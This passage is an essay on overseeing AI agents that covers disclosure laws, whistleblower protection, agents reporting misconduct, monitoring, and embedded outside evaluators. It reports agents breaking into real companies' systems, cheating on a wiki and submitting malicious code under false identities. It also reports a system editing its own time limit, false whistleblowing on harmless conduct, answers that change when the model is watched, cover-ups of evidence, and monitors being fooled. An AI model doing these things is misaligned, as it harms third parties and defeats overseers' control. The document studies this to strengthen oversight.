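None of the intrusions is known to have injured anyone. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover the OpenAI cases.

The European Union asks for more. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, within 15 days in most cases and two days in the worst, according to Nolan. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before Reuters published its story, a regulator knew before the public did, which resembles what happened to the Red Cross's confidential findings on Iraq.

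Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that AI companies cannot be left to decide whether to disclose such events. The strongest argument for that view is that companies with similar failures disclosed them at different speeds. Anthropic published within a week of finding its first three cases, while Google published nothing for nearly two months after it learned of its own. But a company that must report every odd test result may run fewer tests or read fewer transcripts. Requiring a report whenever an agent enters a stranger's system would cover all the intrusions described here without making companies report most odd results.

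### Protection for employees

Employees can see things that users and victims can't, but they risk more by speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it.

Senate Bill 53 forbids developers of these models to retaliate against staff who report concerns, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send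 monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

In one respect, this law gives employees better protection than soldiers have. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. But like the military's law, it does not protect reports to journalists. It would probably not have protected the employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki, both because they went to journalists and because the wiki was not a catastrophic risk. An engineer outside the safety team who comes across an alarming transcript may not be covered either.

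The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger, but it is unlikely to help an engineer in San Francisco.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors who report dangers or legal violations involving AI. It went to a Senate committee.

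### AI models as alarm-raisers

An AI system can raise an alarm because somebody assigned it to watch, or because it came across wrongdoing while doing something else. Assigning AI systems to watch is already common. AI tools helped catch the Hugging Face intrusion, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan had flagged.

These systems have their own weaknesses. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company had to use an openly available Chinese model instead. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its first three cases. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the worst case. Mythos 5 had concluded in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and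 the monitor accepted that conclusion. Australian headquarters similarly believed embellished patrol reports from Afghanistan.

In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reported apparent crime without being assigned to watch for it. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented pharmaceutical company, with access to email and instructions to act boldly on its values. It found evidence that staff had falsified safety data from a clinical trial, and emailed federal regulators. Anthropic wrote that the model would frequently act this way when the scenario combined serious wrongdoing, real tools and encouragement to take initiative.

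Agrawal and colleagues studied the behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). They gave models from several companies an ordinary task, placed evidence of staged misconduct in the files, and recorded whether the model told anyone outside without being asked. Reporting rates differed widely between model families. A prompt that urged the model to act morally raised them substantially. Harder tasks lowered them, as did extra tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the model other things to do. Whether a model reports misconduct therefore depends heavily on how its employer sets it up, and an employer with something to hide could presumably set it up to keep quiet.

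False alarms are a serious problem. In October 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which models sometimes tried to blow the whistle on explicitly harmless conduct, such as a company putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. The models seem to have responded more to the stories' resemblance to accounts of wrongdoing than to any harm in them.

Even if AI agents rarely made mistakes, their false reports could far outnumber their true ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents handle ten million tasks a day and 100 of those tasks involve a serious crime. If agents report 90% of the crimes and wrongly report one in a thousand of the other tasks, the authorities receive 90 true reports and about 10,000 false ones a day. Because fewer than one report in a hundred is true, the people receiving them will soon stop reading them.

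The case for letting models report misconduct is that they may be the only witnesses. If a firm replaces its accounting staff with agents, no clerk will be left to notice fraud. An agent also has no promotion to lose, and it can quote the documents exactly. Lupia and McCubbins would presumably be wary of it as a source, since it faces no penalty for lying and gives up nothing by reporting. But its reports can often be checked against the documents.

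The intrusions are a good reason for caution, because several of the models involved misjudged whether they were attacking a real company. A model that gets this wrong can hardly be trusted to judge from a few files whether its employer is a criminal. Someone could also plant false evidence to make a rival's agent call the police. Anthropic has since told Claude to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

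A sensible compromise is to let the model report internally, to a named person who can check the evidence and is independent of whoever assigned the task. If the whole firm is corrupt, this will fail for the same reason that reports up the chain of command fail.

There is less evidence on whether agents would report other agents. On the wiki they helped one another cheat. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Nobody had asked these agents to report misconduct, so their behavior does not show what they would do if asked.

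### Where the military comparison breaks

Soldiers who stay silent are often afraid of their sergeant or of losing their career. As far as anyone knows, an AI agent has no such fears, so laws against retaliation would not help it. The threat of prison does not affect it either, so the deterrence condition has to be applied to the company. But if a model reports too much, its maker can retrain it so that every later copy reports less. No army can do this to a human witness, and no inspector general receives complaints about such retraining.

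Copies of a model also tend to fail in the same way. In Anthropic's first case, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. All four recognised that the company was real, but none stopped because of it. Soldiers who all fear the same sergeant may stay silent about misconduct, but a medic from another unit may still speak up. Asking a second AI agent to check the first adds little if both are copies of the same model.

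Copies of a model do not always behave identically, however, so running more of them can make harm more likely. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. At a 30% rate, the chance that at least one of five independent runs does harm is 83%. But retraining can improve all the copies at once, which no army has been able to do with its platoons.

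AI agents usually leave better evidence than soldiers do. The army lost the No Gun Ri regiment's log, and witnesses to the British raids in Afghanistan have forgotten things. Anthropic still had the transcript of the January intrusion in August, and it re-ran parts of the later cases with the evidence changed. But the Mythos 5 transcript did not settle what that model "believed", and the model answered later questions inconsistently. It was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

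The largest difference may be speed. Each of Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the agents at Hugging Face carried out more than 17,000 recorded actions in a few days. Thompson's report from My Lai reached his commander the same morning, soon enough to save lives, and Watt's took three months but still led to arrests. An alarm raised three months after an agent's misconduct can help prevent the next case but comes too late to interrupt the first, and some of what an agent does, such as copying private data, cannot be undone.

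Bystanders can sometimes interrupt an AI agent's misconduct. In AISI's most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to press for its approval. The human maintainer rejected the code. AISI learned of the incident from its own security alert, and wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

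## Supervising AI agents directly

An AI company can inspect its agents much more closely than an inspector general can inspect a platoon. Software can record every action an agent takes, and other software can read more of those records than any staff has time to read. Engineers can also rerun an agent from a chosen point with one detail changed, as Anthropic did after the intrusions of 2026. McCubbins and Schwartz complained that patrols waste time on conduct nobody minds and still see only a sample. That complaint is much weaker if a program can read everything overnight.

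But Anthropic had the transcript of its January intrusion for about seven months before its staff found it. Someone still has to interpret a record and stay alert through thousands of harmless entries, and both take effort.

### Before, during and after

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. People can audit an agent's work afterwards, monitor it in real time, or steer the agent by setting limits and giving guidance before it starts.

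One task shows why an audit has to cover an agent's steps as well as its answer. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The team found the shortcut only by retracing the agent's steps.

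Retracing an agent's steps is slow. In a test that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents worked out which two of the American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to spot, as can a military unit's own report of a shooting.

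Anyone monitoring in real time has just as much to read and less time to read it. Ryo, the laboratory's lead researcher on the project, looks for a few telling signs instead of reading everything. In a task about walking flies, he plots the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something has gone wrong. This check takes seconds, but it misses some errors. Some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame while the plot still looks right.

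Steering an agent resembles writing rules of engagement. A user can restrict which files the agent may open, cap its computing time, or require approval for some actions. The agent must not be able to change these limits. When Sakana AI tested a system for automating research in 2024, some experiments exceeded their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

Passi and Singh argue that companies find it easier to add a pause button than to show users what an agent has done, so users get blamed for failures they had no real chance of preventing. Their evidence comes from one laboratory where finding agents' mistakes was people's job, and most users probably check less than they did.

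### Paying people to stay alert

Passi and Singh also note that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep a person vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer.

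A simplified calculation, which is not their model, shows why. Suppose an employer cannot tell whether a reviewer has really read an output. It pays her *w* for each output she approves, or nothing if an error gets through. Reading an output costs her effort worth 10 cents. If she reads them all, she gains *w* − $0.10 on each. If she approves them all unread, and a share *p* contain errors, she averages *w* × (1 − *p*). She gains by reading only if

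*p* × *w* > $0.10.

If one output in ten contains an error, she needs to be paid more than $1 per output. At one in 1,000 she needs $100, and at one in 10,000 she needs $1,000, which no employer would pay. Real reviewers have consciences and can lose their jobs, so the true figures would be lower, but they would still rise as errors became rarer.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that a sensible employer might put off adopting a better AI, accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Accepting failures is often reasonable, since a reviewer who approves everything without checking does less damage when there are fewer errors. It isn't reasonable if one of the remaining errors could be a disaster. Bastani and Cachon suggest that organisations will do better with AI whose weak spots are predictable, because reviewers then know where to look. An employer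 could also plant fake errors. If it did so in one output in every 100, the reviewer in the example would need only about $10.

### Decisions nobody can grade

The law professor Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents are hard to monitor for reasons besides their speed and scale. They can do things that nobody predicted or can easily explain, and some of their tasks have no agreed standard of success. If an agent runs an online shop, its owner could read every decision and still not know whether they were good.

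Kolt's argument applies less to misconduct than to poor judgement. A minister may be unable to tell whether a general's plan is wise, but anyone can see that guards should not keep prisoners naked in the dark. Similarly, an agent should not break into a stranger's computer, and an overseer can establish that one did so even without knowing its reasons. Those reasons matter more for deciding what to fix.

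Kolt describes the use of AI agents to monitor other AI agents as promising but potentially dangerous. The monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and if people come to trust the arrangement, its failures will do more harm. Kolt adds that monitoring finds problems but does not prevent them.

### Software that reads the logs

An automated monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads an agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. If something looks harmful, it alerts a person or pauses the agent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists what to check in a monitor: whether it covers the activity that matters and reliably flags harm, and whether anybody reviews the flags and passes on the serious ones. A soldier's report of misconduct can fail at much the same points.

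Outsiders have quickly found weaknesses in AI companies' internal monitors. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitors and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. METR reported in October that one of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitors in three weeks.

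A monitor also depends on its records. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It said companies should therefore protect their logging tools as carefully as their most critical security systems.

### 100,000 actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, and the record of each is 80 words long, about the average length of the five agents' messages. Reading every record would take about 70 people working full time. The company employs one reviewer, who reads the records of 1,000 actions, chosen at random, in under six hours and recognises 80% of the harmful ones. Her chance of catching any given harmful action is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008.

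Alarms from outside can also catch harmful actions. Suppose people notice 10% of these actions and report half of those, half of the reports reach someone who can stop the agent, and that person confirms 80% of them. The chance of catching a given harmful action this way is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02. If every chance is independent, adding these alarms gives the following results.

| Method | One harmful action | Ten in one day | Ten a day for 30 days |
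|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled review | 0.8% | 7.7% | 91% |
| Outside alarms | 2% | 18% | 99.8% |
| Both | 2.8% | 25% | More than 99.9% |

Sampling will probably expose repeated misconduct within a month, after the agent has taken 300 harmful actions, but it is almost useless against a single disaster. Alarms raised by outsiders more than triple the chance of catching something on the first day. The company would need about three and a half reviewers to match that by sampling alone. But the alarms help only when outsiders can see the harm. If the agent is falsifying the company's own accounts, for example, the first-day chance falls back to 7.7%, the same as with sampling alone.

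Suppose a monitor reads all 100,000 actions and flags seven of the ten harmful ones, along with 0.5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then has about 507 flagged actions to read, which takes less than three hours. About one in 72 of these is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 in her random sample. By the earlier formula, the pay needed to keep her reading drops from $1,000 per item to about $7. If she recognises 80% of the harmful actions she reads, she will almost certainly catch at least one of the seven.

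The danger is that the monitor fails to recognise a whole class of harm, as one of Anthropic's newer monitors did when the company tried it on the Mythos 5 intrusion. It would then miss all ten actions every day, just as inspectors miss every abuse in a platoon they never visit. The reviewer should therefore spend the rest of her day on actions chosen at random. If she reviews 500 of them a day, she has about a 70% chance of discovering the failure within a month.

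### Evaluators inside the company

A company could do all this without disclosing what it found. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access, as government inspectors do at banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic reasons that some of its safety evidence is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it lets outsiders see that evidence and publish their conclusions. The Belgian parliament's committee similarly read secret material on behalf of people who could not see it when it checked Russia's accusation.

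In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements covering METR and three other organisations. The terms looked much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Each organisation has a defined task and sees what OpenAI agrees it needs. METR will study one large training run. Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

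| Arrangement | What evaluators see | Who decides to publish | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review for Anthropic on older terms | One internal risk report | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto | Anything |
| METR inside Anthropic, since October 2026 | About what an employee sees | METR | Non-public information |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, since November 2026 | Models, data and staff relevant to its task | Apollo Research | Confidential information, on request |
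| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | What staff doing similar work see | The evaluator, at least quarterly | Narrowly defined sensitive information |

The older terms did no visible damage, although they look the worst as written. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic could no longer block METR's conclusions after October (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it removed much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were meant to avoid helping other developers. The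 most likely explanation is that the evaluators had seen more secrets, so there was more to cut.

METR could reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and say whether its own findings depended on the missing material, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. It could also disagree in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

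Apollo Research can likewise explain how cuts affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* are stricter about conversations. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This helps keep office gossip out of its reports, but evaluators are most likely to learn things nobody wrote down by talking to staff. The guards at Abu Ghraib, for example, got their rules by word of mouth. Apollo may at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

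OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A short delay makes sense when an evaluator finds a security hole that the company has not fixed. The length of the delay matters, though, because the models change quickly. METR published its October assessment on 5 November, while the Pentagon's inspector general took 19 months to review the civilian-harm plan.

### What resident evaluators cannot settle

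The companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator that holds secrets from several of them is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Independence is another difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Goodfire, the fourth organisation at OpenAI, will analyse the internal activity of the company's models, which could reveal things a model leaves out of its written reasoning. But it will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like a contract job. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down.

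There are also few evaluators. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The company's own reviewers had the same problem.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic difficulty. An inspector compares what he finds with a rule, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and training may only teach models to do well on the existing tests. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, other researchers cannot check the reasoning or use it to develop better standards. On that view, Anthropic's cuts to METR's evidence did more harm than the lack of a veto did good.

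Both companies host these evaluators voluntarily and could presumably stop. The law requires less. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check each year that they comply with the law. A company could pass that audit even if its framework overlooks the worst thing its agents might do.
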